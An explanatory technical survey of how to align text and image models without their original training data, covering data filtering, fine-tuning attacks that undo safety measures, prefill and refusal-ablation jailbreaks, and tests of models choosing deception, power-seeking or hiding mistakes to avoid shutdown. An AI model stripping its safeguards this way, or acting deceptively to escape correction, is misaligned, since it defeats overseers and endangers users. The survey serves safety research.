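# Aligning a trained generative model without its original training data

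## What it means to align a model without its training data

Aligning a generative model means changing its behaviour so that its outputs match what people want, such as text that follows instructions or images without a forbidden subject. The company that trained the model can use everything that went into the training. Most other people have only the finished model, and often they can only access it over the internet. They cannot clean the data and retrain, so they have to adjust the outputs as the model produces them or change the model itself.

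A generative model is a function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, that produces new text, images, sound or video. For each request c, it represents a probability distribution over possible outputs x, written p(x | c), in which some outputs are more likely than others. The model generates an output by sampling from this distribution, so the same request can produce different outputs. Faults are also a matter of probability, and a model may produce a slur once in ten answers or once in ten million. Much of alignment consists of moving probability from bad outputs to good ones.

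A language model generates text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the text so far, and a sampling rule picks one. That token is added to the text, and the process repeats until the model produces a stop marker. The probability of a whole answer x to a prompt c is the product of the probabilities of its tokens: p(x | c) = p(x₁ | c) · p(x₂ | c, x₁) · p(x₃ | c, x₁, x₂) · …

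Diffusion models, the usual design for images and video, work on the whole output at once. As Li, Gu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Video Generation Models*, sampling starts from random noise, usually in a compressed representation of the picture rather than in pixels. At each step the network removes a little of the noise, guided by the prompt, and at the end a decoder turns the clean representation into pixels. There are no tokens to pick, but someone who controls the process can adjust the unfinished picture at every step.

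Both kinds of model go through the same stages. In pretraining, the developer repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's predictions of a very large collection of text, images or other data, called the pretraining corpus. For NVIDIA's language model Nemotron 3 Super, the corpus contained 25 trillion tokens, according to *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). Post-training is any later change to the weights. It uses a smaller, more deliberately chosen set of data, called the alignment data, which consists of good answers to imitate or pairs of answers labeled with the one people preferred. Test time, or inference time, is when the finished model runs with its weights fixed. Li and colleagues also count control at inference time as post-training. Distinguishing the two is useful for someone without the data, because changing weights requires access to them and steering outputs often does not.

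### Three kinds of missing data

"Training data" covers at least three things, and a person may lack one of them while holding the others.

Outsiders almost never have the pretraining corpus. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, describe such data as "often massive, proprietary, or unavailable". Developers treat the data mixture as a trade secret. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, argue that copyright lawsuits over training data also discourage disclosure, and they note that Anthropic settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Some companies train on their users' data and could not publish it without exposing those users. Even someone with the corpus could seldom afford to train on it again, because it is so large. Training the Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours on NVIDIA's H100 processors, a figure that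 Drayson (2026) cites in *Jupiter-N Technical Report*.

With the original training data and enough computing power, a developer could filter out the harmful part and retrain the model. Replay takes less computing power. It mixes old examples into new training so that the model does not forget what it knew. Forgetting can be severe. In *Upweighting Easy Samples in Fine-Tuning Mitigates Forgetting* (Sanyal, Prairie and colleagues, 2025), a small image classifier's accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, fell from 69.76% to 19.58% after ordinary further training on other image collections. The original data would also permit an audit, such as a search for a particular person's records or for test questions that the model had already seen. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues examined adequately discloses the overlap between its training data and its tests.

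Alignment data is far smaller than pretraining data and so easier to share, but developers have other reasons to withhold it. It is expensive to collect, may contain real users' conversations, and accounts for much of the difference between companies' assistants. A team that had it could see which behaviour the developer meant to teach, correct bad labels, and replay the examples during its own training. Without it, a team that adapts a chat model to a new task may weaken the model's refusals and have no original examples to restore them.

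The last kind consists of the specific examples that someone wants removed from the model, such as a patient's records, a novel or a set of illegal photographs. These examples are often missing because they were deleted. A company that honours a request to erase a record no longer has it, but the model's weights still retain whatever was learned from it. Some material is illegal to keep. When the unwanted thing is a skill or an attitude, it may be impossible to identify the documents it came from. Exact removal means retraining from scratch on the corpus without the unwanted examples, which requires both the examples, to identify what to exclude, and the rest of the corpus. A publisher that wants its own book removed from a model has the book but not the rest of the corpus.

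Aligning a model without its original training data can still involve other data. Sanyal and colleagues call their setting "data-oblivious", meaning that the person has the pretrained model but no information specific to its pretraining. This excludes even statistics computed from the old data, such as estimates of how much each weight matters to the old tasks. A new dataset for the new task is allowed, and in practice so are prompts and rewards (numbers that score how desirable an output is). The amount of new data varies widely, from three worked examples for one prompting method to the roughly 200,000 examples of hardware-design code on which Marek and colleagues trained a small Llama model. Rewards also bring in data indirectly, because a reward model has usually learned from preferences that somebody collected.

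Training on text that the model itself generates is a borderline case. *Context-Free Synthetic Data Mitigates Forgetting* (2025) treats it as data-oblivious because it requires only the model, whereas *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026) discusses synthetic replay among methods with access to pretraining data. The first classification seems better for practical purposes, because anyone who can run the model can sample from it.

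### How much developers disclose

Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives a rough measure of how common this position is. Researchers at Stanford and other universities count how many of 100 indicators each large AI company satisfies. In the 2025 edition, by Wan and colleagues, the 13 companies averaged 40.69, down from 58 in 2024. Some of the fall probably reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new and the team tightened others, but the paper also reports that some companies stopped disclosing things they had disclosed before.

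Companies disclose little about training data even by that standard. Five indicators cover the basic properties of the data: its size, its languages, its subjects, whether any third party has direct access to it, and whether an outsider could rebuild it from the description. Companies satisfied 15% of these on average, and eight of the 13 satisfied none. They satisfied an average of 31% of the 12 indicators about how they acquired their data.

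Releasing the weights helps less than one might expect. Five of the 13 companies do so for their flagship model:

| Developer and model | How it acquired data (12 indicators) | Properties of the data (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Granite 3.3 | 100% | 100% |
| AI21 Labs, Jamba 1.6 | 92% | 0% |
| Meta, Llama 4 | 33% | 20% |
| DeepSeek, DeepSeek-R1 | 17% | 20% |
| Alibaba, Qwen 3 | 17% | 20% |

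Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba each earned their 20% from a single point, for stating how large the data was. The indicator that matters for filtering or replay is third-party access, which only IBM satisfied among these five. Over all 100 indicators, IBM scored 95, DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. The Index team's Stanford HAI article *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* calls a model open if its weights are public and a company transparent if it discloses its practices, and notes that openness does not guarantee transparency.

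The 2025 edition came out in December of that year, and no 2026 edition seems to have appeared as of early December 2026. Newer evidence supports the same conclusion. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative's definition. However, it mentions a Swiss public consortium that released weights, data and training code together, though that release was evidently not among the sixteen. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for German public bodies, notes that Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to be transparent. They must publish a summary of the training content, which may help an auditor but can't be replayed in training.

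### An exception: Nemotron 3 Super

NVIDIA declined to take part in the Index but has published far more of its data than most companies that did. Its *Nemotron 3 Super Training Recipe* lets anyone with the hardware rerun the pipeline from pretraining onward. Drayson, of Locai Labs and University College London, chose Nemotron 3 Super as the base for Jupiter-N, citing its openness as one reason. Jupiter-N adds Welsh and British cultural knowledge and is better at using a computer terminal.

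The training mixture held about 116,000 examples. Most were new: Welsh parliamentary proceedings and legislation with English translations, translated chats, and records of terminal sessions. Roughly a fifth were included to preserve the model's existing abilities. Of these, 15,000 came directly from NVIDIA's own post-training data, and about 10,000 were outputs of the unmodified model. Accuracy on a 50-question Welsh version of a school science test rose from 54% to 72%, a gain of only nine answers. Accuracy on a 400-question Welsh test of general knowledge rose from 56% to 61.25%. English-language arithmetic and instruction following held steady or improved slightly, and the model completed somewhat fewer harmful tasks on a safety test.

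So the model kept its old abilities, but these results do not separate the contribution of the original data from that of the model's own outputs. Drayson replayed alignment data and used none of the 25-trillion-token corpus directly, although it was available. Drayson had earlier applied the same general method to Alibaba's Qwen 3, whose data is not public.

A "fully open" model may also come without some of its training data. Drayson describes all of the model's training datasets as publicly disclosed, whereas *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) promised to release the data that NVIDIA has the right to redistribute. Rerunning the recipe may therefore produce a slightly different model, though this hardly matters for most purposes short of exact removal. The released part is large enough that other researchers use it. *Replay on Demand* (2026) used Nemotron data in place of Qwen3.5's missing corpus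 and still saw much less forgetting.

### What remains accessible

Without the training data, the available alignment methods depend on how much access one has to the model. For eight of the 13 flagship models in the 2025 Index, outsiders have only an interface that returns outputs and sometimes their probabilities. *A Survey on Training-free Alignment of Large Language Models* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2025) groups methods that leave the weights unchanged by when they act. Some change the request before the model starts writing, some intervene while it writes, and some filter or revise the finished text. Intervening during writing often requires access to the model's internals, which the survey identifies as the main obstacle to using such methods on closed models.

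A person may have both the model's weights and a related model that has already been aligned. The difference between a model before and after alignment reflects what the alignment rewarded. *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (2026) trains a small image generation model with a reward, then uses the difference between its original and trained versions to steer a large model without changing the large model's weights. *DeRaDiff* (2026) blends an original diffusion model with its aligned version during denoising, so the user can make the alignment stronger or weaker without retraining.

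Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What one can reach | What it permits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Instructions and worked examples in the prompt; screening requests; picking the best of several outputs; filtering or rewriting them | URIAL, in Pan and colleagues' survey: three examples and one system prompt |
| Output probabilities | Making some tokens likelier and others less likely as the model writes | CoCA, in the same survey: measures how a safety prompt shifts the probabilities and amplifies the shift |
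| Internal activations (the numbers a network computes between input and output) | Detecting a problem inside the model; pushing the activations in a chosen direction | Guidance vectors, which several methods in the survey extract and apply |
| Weights | Further training on new examples or rewards; averaging old and new weights; removing a concept; full control of each denoising step | Jupiter-N |
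| Weights plus a related aligned model | Using the difference between the two as a ready-made signal | *DeRaDiff*; *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment* |

The ordering in the table is approximate. A related model can help someone who lacks the main model's weights. For example, Pan and colleagues describe δ-Unlearning, which learns a correction from small models and applies it to the output probabilities of a large closed model. Some companies also sell fine-tuning as a service, so customers can change weights without seeing them. The second row fits language models much better than diffusion models, which have no list of token probabilities to adjust. Their nearest equivalent is the network's estimate at each denoising step, but commercial image services normally return only the finished picture.

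## Deciding whether the fault can still be fixed after pretraining

Access to a model's weights makes many changes possible, but some faults come from the pretraining corpus, and later work can only partly correct them.

How much this matters depends on whether the fault concerns knowledge, values or surface behaviour. In a knowledge fault, the model has learned something it should not have, or lacks information it needs. A fault in values affects the choices it makes when aims conflict, such as whether it admits a mistake that could get it shut down. Surface faults affect things such as tone, format and whether the model refuses a harmful request.

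The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers train several copies of a model from scratch, vary only the pretraining data, and then give every copy the same post-training. These experiments are expensive, so the models have at most 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models, and each condition often gets only one training run.

### Knowledge

The simplest way to keep knowledge out of a model is to remove documents on the subject before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without text on biology that could help someone make a weapon. The strong filter used only a list of terms and dropped any document that contained at least two of them. This removed 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in the final stage, when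 developers add higher-quality text. A weaker version passed the flagged final-stage documents to a small classifier and dropped 4.96%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

The team measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of harmless facts that stand in for dangerous ones. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on it, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also scored each answer without showing the model the others. In that format, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge showed no clear loss.

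For comparison, the team took an unfiltered model and applied circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal activations on harmful examples and preserves them on benign ones. With the weights left unchanged, it did about as well as filtering, scoring slightly better on multiple choice and slightly worse in the other format. Filtering did better under fine-tuning, which is further training on a small dataset. The team fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden biology, and the filtered models withstood this more than ten times as long as models protected by the best post-training methods. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

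The Wikipedia result should worry a well-meaning team because suppression added after pretraining can disappear while the model is learning something unrelated. It therefore makes sense to apply suppression last and to test it again after every update.

Filtering also has gaps. Filtered models still answered well when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking interfered with this, and the two methods together covered more attacks than either alone, but no defense withstood fine-tuning combined with such a passage. A model may also work out harmful facts from harmless ones. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) studied this using an artificial world of drugs and health outcomes. They counted text recommending a drug as a way to cause harm as unsafe, but not text listing a drug's side effects. After they removed all unsafe text, a small model still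 gave harmful answers 30.60% of the time if the attacker wrote the opening words of the reply, and 43.20% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. Removing every mention of a harmful outcome brought both figures close to zero, but it also cut accuracy on legitimate questions from 73.46% to 53.89%, because people need to know about side effects.

O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many for testing how durable filtering is, but they argue that the real obstacle for an attacker would be getting good data, since the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already has the data could reverse the safeguard for less than $100 of computing.

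Maiwald and colleagues' own experiments, from October 2026, are the best check on the idea outside ordinary text. Protein language models learn to predict hidden amino acids in protein sequences, and biologists use them to estimate what a mutation will do. The team trained models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering hurt the larger models more. From the smallest size to the largest, the correlation between predicted and measured mutation effects on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering but only 0.071 with it. On other proteins, the gains were almost identical (0.232 and 0.231). The effect was uneven, with one family, the retroviruses, accounting for about 77.5% of the 3-billion-parameter model's loss in predicting viral sequences.

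Fine-tuning on the removed sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance. The most expensive case took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 processor and cost $47 to $79. Recovery needed at most 1.4 billion tokens, compared with 315 billion for pretraining, and most of the sequences are public. The cost rose with model size, so filtering might be a more serious obstacle in much larger models.

The experiments that break a filter also show that someone without the corpus can easily add missing knowledge, either through the prompt or by fine-tuning on material about the subject. Removing knowledge is much harder. Unlearning methods try to do this after pretraining, but O'Brien and colleagues note that fine-tuning for several hundred steps or fewer can consistently undo the existing methods.

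### Values

Filtering works less well on bad tendencies than on dangerous facts. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another team had trained on text filtered for toxic and harmful content, and found that these models did not consistently resist fine-tuning attacks better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesize that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, whereas a model needs no precise knowledge to be toxic or comply with a harmful request. This fits the results below, in which adding good examples did more than removing bad ones.

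*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) studied how text about AI in the corpus affects a model's behavior as an AI assistant. It compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters. One was trained on the ordinary corpus, and another on a corpus with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on the ordinary corpus plus synthetic documents, about 1% of all tokens, which showed AI systems behaving well in high-stakes situations for one model and badly for the other. The test had 4,174 questions, each offering one aligned and one misaligned action. The team wrote synthetic documents to match some of the questions and held out the rest. The table gives the share of misaligned choices before any post-training.

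| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Questions held back |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 preference pairs. With an instruction in the system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time. The model trained on the ordinary corpus, which had only post-training to align it, did so 34% of the time.

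That gap probably overstates the advantage of pretraining. The questions tested deception and power-seeking, which the synthetic documents covered, while the safety examples in post-training mostly dealt with misuse and toxic language. Tice and colleagues point out this mismatch. Post-training examples about deception and power-seeking might have closed some of the gap. Strangely, the model trained on documents about misaligned AI also did better after post-training than the ordinary one, possibly because post-training can more easily target behaviour that the model has already learned to represent.

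The most useful result for an outsider comes from a version in which the team waited until the base model (the model before post-training) was finished, then trained it on 1 billion more tokens, well under 1% of what it had already seen. Half of these tokens came from synthetic documents about aligned AI, and half were replayed from the last stage of base training. After post-training, this model made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% for a model that saw about ten times as many such documents, spread throughout its training. The late-trained model averaged 47% on seven tests of general ability, two points below the ordinary model.

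Someone who has only the weights could copy much of this. Other language models can write the documents, as they did for Tice and colleagues. Text from public sources or from the model itself would have to stand in for the replayed half. The compute needed is modest for a model of this size. A full pretraining run took about 20,000 H100-hours for 550 billion tokens, so 1 billion tokens should take roughly 36 H100-hours, and the 4 billion tokens of supervised post-training about 150 more. The base model is the harder requirement, because the team inserted the documents before post-training. Someone who has only the finished chat model would be trying something different, and might damage its existing behaviour.

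There is also evidence against relying on late insertion. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a constitution, a document setting out the values they wanted. A language model then used it to write short first-person comments on about 10% of the pretraining documents, as a well-behaved assistant might. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added 0.55% to the corpus. The team trained 3-billion-parameter models on 500 billion tokens, with the comments spread throughout pretraining, only in its final stage, or absent. The first two versions learned from exactly the same tokens in a different order. All the models then had the same post-training on 300,000 conversations written in the same reflective style, so the model without comments shows the effect of post-training alone.

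On moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training data, the early model, which was trained with comments throughout, chose the risky option 18 percentage points less often than the post-training-only model and 19 points less often than the late model. Inserting comments late therefore did not help on this test. The early model also ranked truthfulness and justice as its highest values, while the other two favoured learning and creativity. Varying the share of safety examples in post-training from 0% to 60% barely changed the scores on these dilemmas. With 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, however, the early model led the other two by only about 2 to 4 points, so a smaller study could easily have missed the effect.

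Post-training still mattered, because the gains on the dilemmas appeared only when the post-training conversations matched the style of the comments. An outsider who inherits a base model with good values could therefore hide those values by using unsuitable alignment data.

The type of text may explain why the two teams disagree about late insertion. Model size cannot explain it, since Tice and colleagues used the larger models. Their documents described AI systems in the sort of situation that the test posed, and even the held-back questions came from writing about AI risk. Minder and colleagues' comments were about ordinary web pages, and their dilemmas were further from the training data. Perhaps late documents teach a model how to act in the kinds of situations they cover without changing its priorities elsewhere. This is a guess until someone tries both kinds of text on both tests.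 Both tests also record choices between fixed options, which may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

Li and colleagues' Safety Reflection Pretraining, from *Beyond Safe Data*, teaches something between a value and a habit. A small classifier judges every stretch of up to about 100 words in the corpus, and the label "Safe" or "Unsafe" goes into the text directly after it. An unsafe label comes with an end marker, so the model learns to stop writing. The team trained a model with 1.7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of this text and used the same format in post-training. They compared it with a model that met the labels only in post-training:

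| Judging whether a response is unsafe | Labels in post-training only | Labels in both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe responses caught | 80.35% | 91.22% |
| Unsafe verdicts that were correct | 97.75% | 94.89% |

Both models kept the habit after harmless fine-tuning, but the model that had learned it late soon lost it when fine-tuned on harmful examples. In tests up to 4 billion parameters, the late model's ability to judge responses improved quickly with size, so starting early may help less in larger models.

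The protection also depends on the provider keeping control of the model, so starting in pretraining did not make the model safe to hand over. In the main tests, the provider mixed 30 of its own examples into each customer's fine-tuning data and added a tag that prompted the model to start checking. Without those two measures, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 20.75% after harmless fine-tuning and from 7% to 79.50% after harmful fine-tuning.

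### Surface behaviour

Changes made late in training work best on surface behaviour. In Minder and colleagues' experiments, comments inserted only in the final stage made the model at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals) as comments spread throughout. Adding safety examples to post-training helped a great deal until they made up about 5% of the mixture, and only a little after that.

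Refusals were also easy to lose. After fine-tuning on 60,000 chemistry examples, every model became more willing to answer direct harmful requests, and the success rate of these requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%. Early training gave no clear protection. Replaying safety data equal to 5% of the chemistry set brought the rate back to about 2%. In another test, removing the direction in the models' activations that controls refusal made all of them easy to jailbreak, but those with comments from the start kept their lead on values. Refusals seem easier to remove than values.

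The corpus can still affect surface behaviour in ways that are hard to guess. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 600 billion tokens. They started with only safe text and added refusals and harmful pages rewritten to explain the danger after 0%, 20% or 60% of training, or never. With ordinary sampling, the base model that saw only safe text was the least safe. Adding the other material after 20% of training was among the best choices at every stage they tested.

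The best timing changed with SafeBeam, a sampling method that drops continuations likely to lead to a special "potentially unsafe" tag. It worked best when the tags had been in the corpus from the start. An outsider cannot simply apply SafeBeam to a model that never learned the tags. Filtering out harmful text does not necessarily mean that a model needs less safety training.

### Why alignment wears off

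*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposed the most influential explanation for this fragility, elasticity. The paper starts from the known equivalence between prediction and compression, in which a model that predicts a text better needs fewer bits to encode it. It treats the model as a compressor of limited capacity that has to encode both the pretraining corpus, D₁, and the alignment data, D₂. The model's best probabilities for the combined data are an average of the probabilities for each set, weighted by size, so the larger pretraining corpus dominates.

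Now suppose that someone adds a small third dataset, such as a customer's fine-tuning examples. If the corpus is k times as large as the alignment data, the theorem says that the model's fit to the alignment data worsens about k times as fast as its fit to the corpus, up to a constant factor. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the weaker one does most of the stretching:

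|D₁| · ΔKL₁ ∝ |D₂| · ΔKL₂

Here |D| is the size of a dataset, and ΔKL is the change in KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output distribution is from that dataset's. With a corpus of 25 trillion tokens and 5 billion tokens of alignment data, k would be 5,000.

The theorem describes a model trained on all three datasets together, so it doesn't account for the order of training. This weakness matters here because real models learn from the datasets one after another.

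Ji and colleagues tested two consequences, resistance and rebound. To measure resistance, they saved copies of Llama models at several points during fine-tuning, then trained earlier copies to imitate later ones and later copies to imitate earlier ones. Training later copies to imitate earlier ones gave a lower training loss in all 27 comparisons, though some differences were tiny (0.1719 against 0.1721 in one case). To measure rebound, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of positive film reviews or safe answers, and then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Models with more of the good training scored higher at first, but their scores fell faster and ended lower. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining. But the second batch of examples also trained the models toward bad behaviour, so the fall does not prove that they were reverting to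 what they had learned from the pretraining corpus.

Later work supports part of this account. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on harmless instructions, comparing the examples that called for the largest weight changes with examples near the median. For Llama 3.1, the large-change examples left the model closer to its pretrained version (a KL divergence of 0.51, against 0.68 for the median examples) and further from its aligned one (0.14 against 0.06). Attacks on the model also succeeded more often, at a rate of 15.1% against 4.9%. So harmless fine-tuning can push a model back toward its pretrained state, but the choice of examples matters a lot. Many of the damaging examples called for a very short answer where the aligned model would have written a long one. The team also checked whether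 these examples pushed the weights directly back toward their pretrained values, and found only modest signs of this, in different components of the two models.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, confirm that alignment rebounds but explain it without the size of the corpus. In their analysis, the effect of fine-tuning depends on a driving force, which comes from the new data, and a rebound force, which comes from the model's current state. In the simplest case the rebound force is:

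−π⁺ · Σ(p⁺)² + π⁻ · Σ(p⁻)²

π⁺ is the probability that the model's answer will turn out aligned, and π⁻ is the probability that it will not. p⁺ and p⁻ are the next-token probabilities within each group of answers. The sum of squares is close to 1 when one token dominates and small when many are possible. If both sums are 0.5, a model that is aligned 95% of the time has a rebound force of −0.45, and one that is aligned 5% of the time has +0.45. Bad behaviour is therefore subject to the same reversal as good behaviour. A narrow range of outputs, which comes from repetitive training data, makes the reversal stronger.

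Huang and colleagues also predicted that a model that had lost its alignment would regain it faster than it had first learned it. They found this in experiments on safety, sentiment, and broad misbehaviour caused by narrow training. Their account is more encouraging for someone without the original training data, who can at least vary the alignment data and keep some of it for repairs.

Minder and colleagues' results also count against an explanation based only on the amount of data. Their comments made up about half a percent of the training tokens, and the early and late models were trained on the same comments, yet only the early models acquired different priorities. The timing of the data and the number of contexts it appears in seem to matter at least as much as its amount.

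### A short test for a given fault

The following questions help determine what can be done about a fault. They are based on evidence from language and protein models, so applying them to image models is an extrapolation.

1. **Can the prompt produce the right behaviour?** Sample a few hundred answers with clear instructions, worked examples or a document containing the relevant facts. If good answers turn up regularly, the fault is *fixable now*, because the original model has enough coverage (it already gives good outputs a reasonable probability). If good answers appear only with the document, the model lacks knowledge, which is also *fixable now* by supplying the document each time or training on the subject.

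2. **Does unwanted knowledge have to be gone, or only out of reach?** If users see only outputs and one team controls all later training, suppression may be enough and the fault is *partly fixable*. If other people will get the weights, or someone requires exact removal, it *needs retraining* on a filtered corpus. Even then, a determined person with the right data can put the knowledge back.

3. **Does a correction to the model's values carry over to unfamiliar situations?** Write the test situations before training and keep them out of the alignment data. A correction that works only in familiar situations makes the fault *partly fixable*. If the aim is to change the model's priorities in general, assume that it *needs retraining*, since late insertion failed in the one direct comparison on unfamiliar dilemmas.

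4. **Does the correction survive unrelated training?** Fine-tune a copy briefly on harmless data and measure again. If the fault comes back, count it as *partly fixable*, keep the alignment data to mix into later training, and repeat the check after every update.

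## Setting the target and finding a reward without the original data

Once a fault looks fixable, someone has to decide which outputs should become more likely and how much of the model's present behaviour should stay the same. A developer with the original data could check what has stayed the same against that data. Everyone else can check it against the original model as they received it.

This works because pretraining makes a model's output distribution resemble that of its corpus, so the model is an approximate record of the data. Anyone with access to the model's probabilities can check how likely it was to produce a given output. A chat model also reflects the effects of earlier post-training, which are absent from the corpus.

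Without such a standard, training on a reward alone damages the model's output. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that the model that maximises a reward gives all its probability to the highest-scoring output, even if the reward perfectly measures what people want, so a model trained this way to write poems would write the same poem every time. Researchers have seen milder versions of this in translation, summarisation and dialogue, where the text became repetitive and less fluent. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the original model.

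### KL divergence and the tilted distribution

The penalty uses the KL divergence of the new model from the original. For a new distribution q and an original distribution p over the same outputs, it is

KL(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) · log( q(x) / p(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs, and the logarithm is natural. KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. It is infinite if q can produce an output that p cannot. Estimating it requires samples from the new model and the probabilities both models assign to them, but no training data.

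The standard objective rewards good outputs and charges for change. Leaving out the prompt c for brevity, it is

J(q) = E_q[ r(x) ] − β · KL(q ‖ p)

Here r(x) is the reward for output x, E_q is the average over outputs from q, and β is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from the original model.

The best q has an exact formula. Multiply each output's original probability by exp(r(x)/β), then divide by the total, Z, so that the probabilities add up to 1 again:

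p*(x) = p(x) · exp(r(x)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ p(x) · exp(r(x)/β)

This is called the tilted distribution. To see why it is the best choice, take logarithms and solve for the reward:

r(x) = β · log( p*(x) / p(x) ) + β · log Z

Putting this into the objective makes the terms in p(x) cancel, which leaves

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ p*)

The first term does not depend on q. The second is zero when q equals p* and lowers the score otherwise, so p* is the only maximum. As Dymetman (2026) emphasises in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, the proof relies only on KL divergence never being negative. Physicists and control theorists used the same formula long before language-model researchers rediscovered it. The formula also holds for diffusion models (*The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment*, 2026). *Noise-Space Reward Alignment for Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) applies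 it to the random noise from which an image starts.

Suppose that a model can give three answers, A, B and C, with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and that their rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With β = 1, the multipliers are 1, 2.72 and 7.39, which give 0.70, 0.68 and 0.37. These add up to 1.75, and dividing by that total gives about 0.40, 0.39 and 0.21. Other values of β give different results:

| | A | B | C | Average reward | KL from original |
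|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| β = 5 | 0.65 | 0.28 | 0.07 | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| β = 1 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.21 | 0.81 | 0.25 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.004 | 0.08 | 0.91 | 1.91 | 2.54 |

A large β keeps the model close to the original, and a small one pushes it towards the highest-scoring answer. With β = 1, always answering C would earn a reward of 2 but incur a penalty of about 3, which is worse than leaving the model unchanged. Some papers, including *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) and *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), define β as the inverse of the β used here, so a large β in those papers means a strong tilt.

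However small β is, the target gives zero probability to any output that the original model could not produce, whatever its reward. This is one reason coverage matters.

The tilt also preserves the original model's faults. For any two outputs,

p*(x₁) / p*(x₂) = p(x₁) / p(x₂) · exp( (r(x₁) − r(x₂)) / β )

If two outputs have the same reward, their relative odds do not change. For example, if a model calls a nurse "she" nine times as often as "he" and the reward ignores pronouns, the tilted model will keep that ratio among answers that are otherwise equally good. Even a fault that the reward penalises can partly remain. In the example with β = 1, the worst answer is still the most likely. For outright bans, Korbak and colleagues describe a different target, which gives forbidden outputs zero probability and rescales the rest without changing their relative odds.

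Nobody can compute Z exactly for a real language model, because the sum covers every possible text. Practical methods therefore approximate p*, either by sampling from the original model and selecting or steering the results, or by changing the model's weights. Choosing the target and reaching it are separate problems, as Korbak and colleagues stress, so a better algorithm cannot fix a bad reward.

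### Public preference sets

A team without the developer's preference data can train a reward model on someone else's labelled pairs. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that the probability of people preferring answer x₁ to answer x₂ is

1 / ( 1 + exp( r(x₂) − r(x₁) ) )

An output whose reward is one point higher than another's therefore has a 73% chance of being preferred. The reward model is usually a language model with an added layer that outputs a single number. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as likely as possible.

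Public data are fairly plentiful. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) trains on 115,396 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness set and 42,254 from its harmlessness set. *RightDiff* (2026) uses newer collections, including HelpSteer3, in which professional annotators also explain their ratings, and Code-Preference-Pairs, which pairs correct programs with versions containing deliberate bugs.

Reward models can inherit biases from the language models they are built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, examined ten leading reward models based on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They scored every word in a psychological word list as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Llama-based models ranked words about individual achievement, such as "success", relatively higher, while the Gemma-based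 models did so for words about relationships, such as "love". When the team trained new reward models from both families on identical data, about 77,000 pairs narrowed the gap but did not close it. It took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to reduce the gap substantially, and even then a gap remained between Qwen-based models and the other two families.

A bias in the original model can therefore enter the target twice, through p and through a reward model built on the same base. A reward model from a different family would avoid this duplication but bring in that family's biases.

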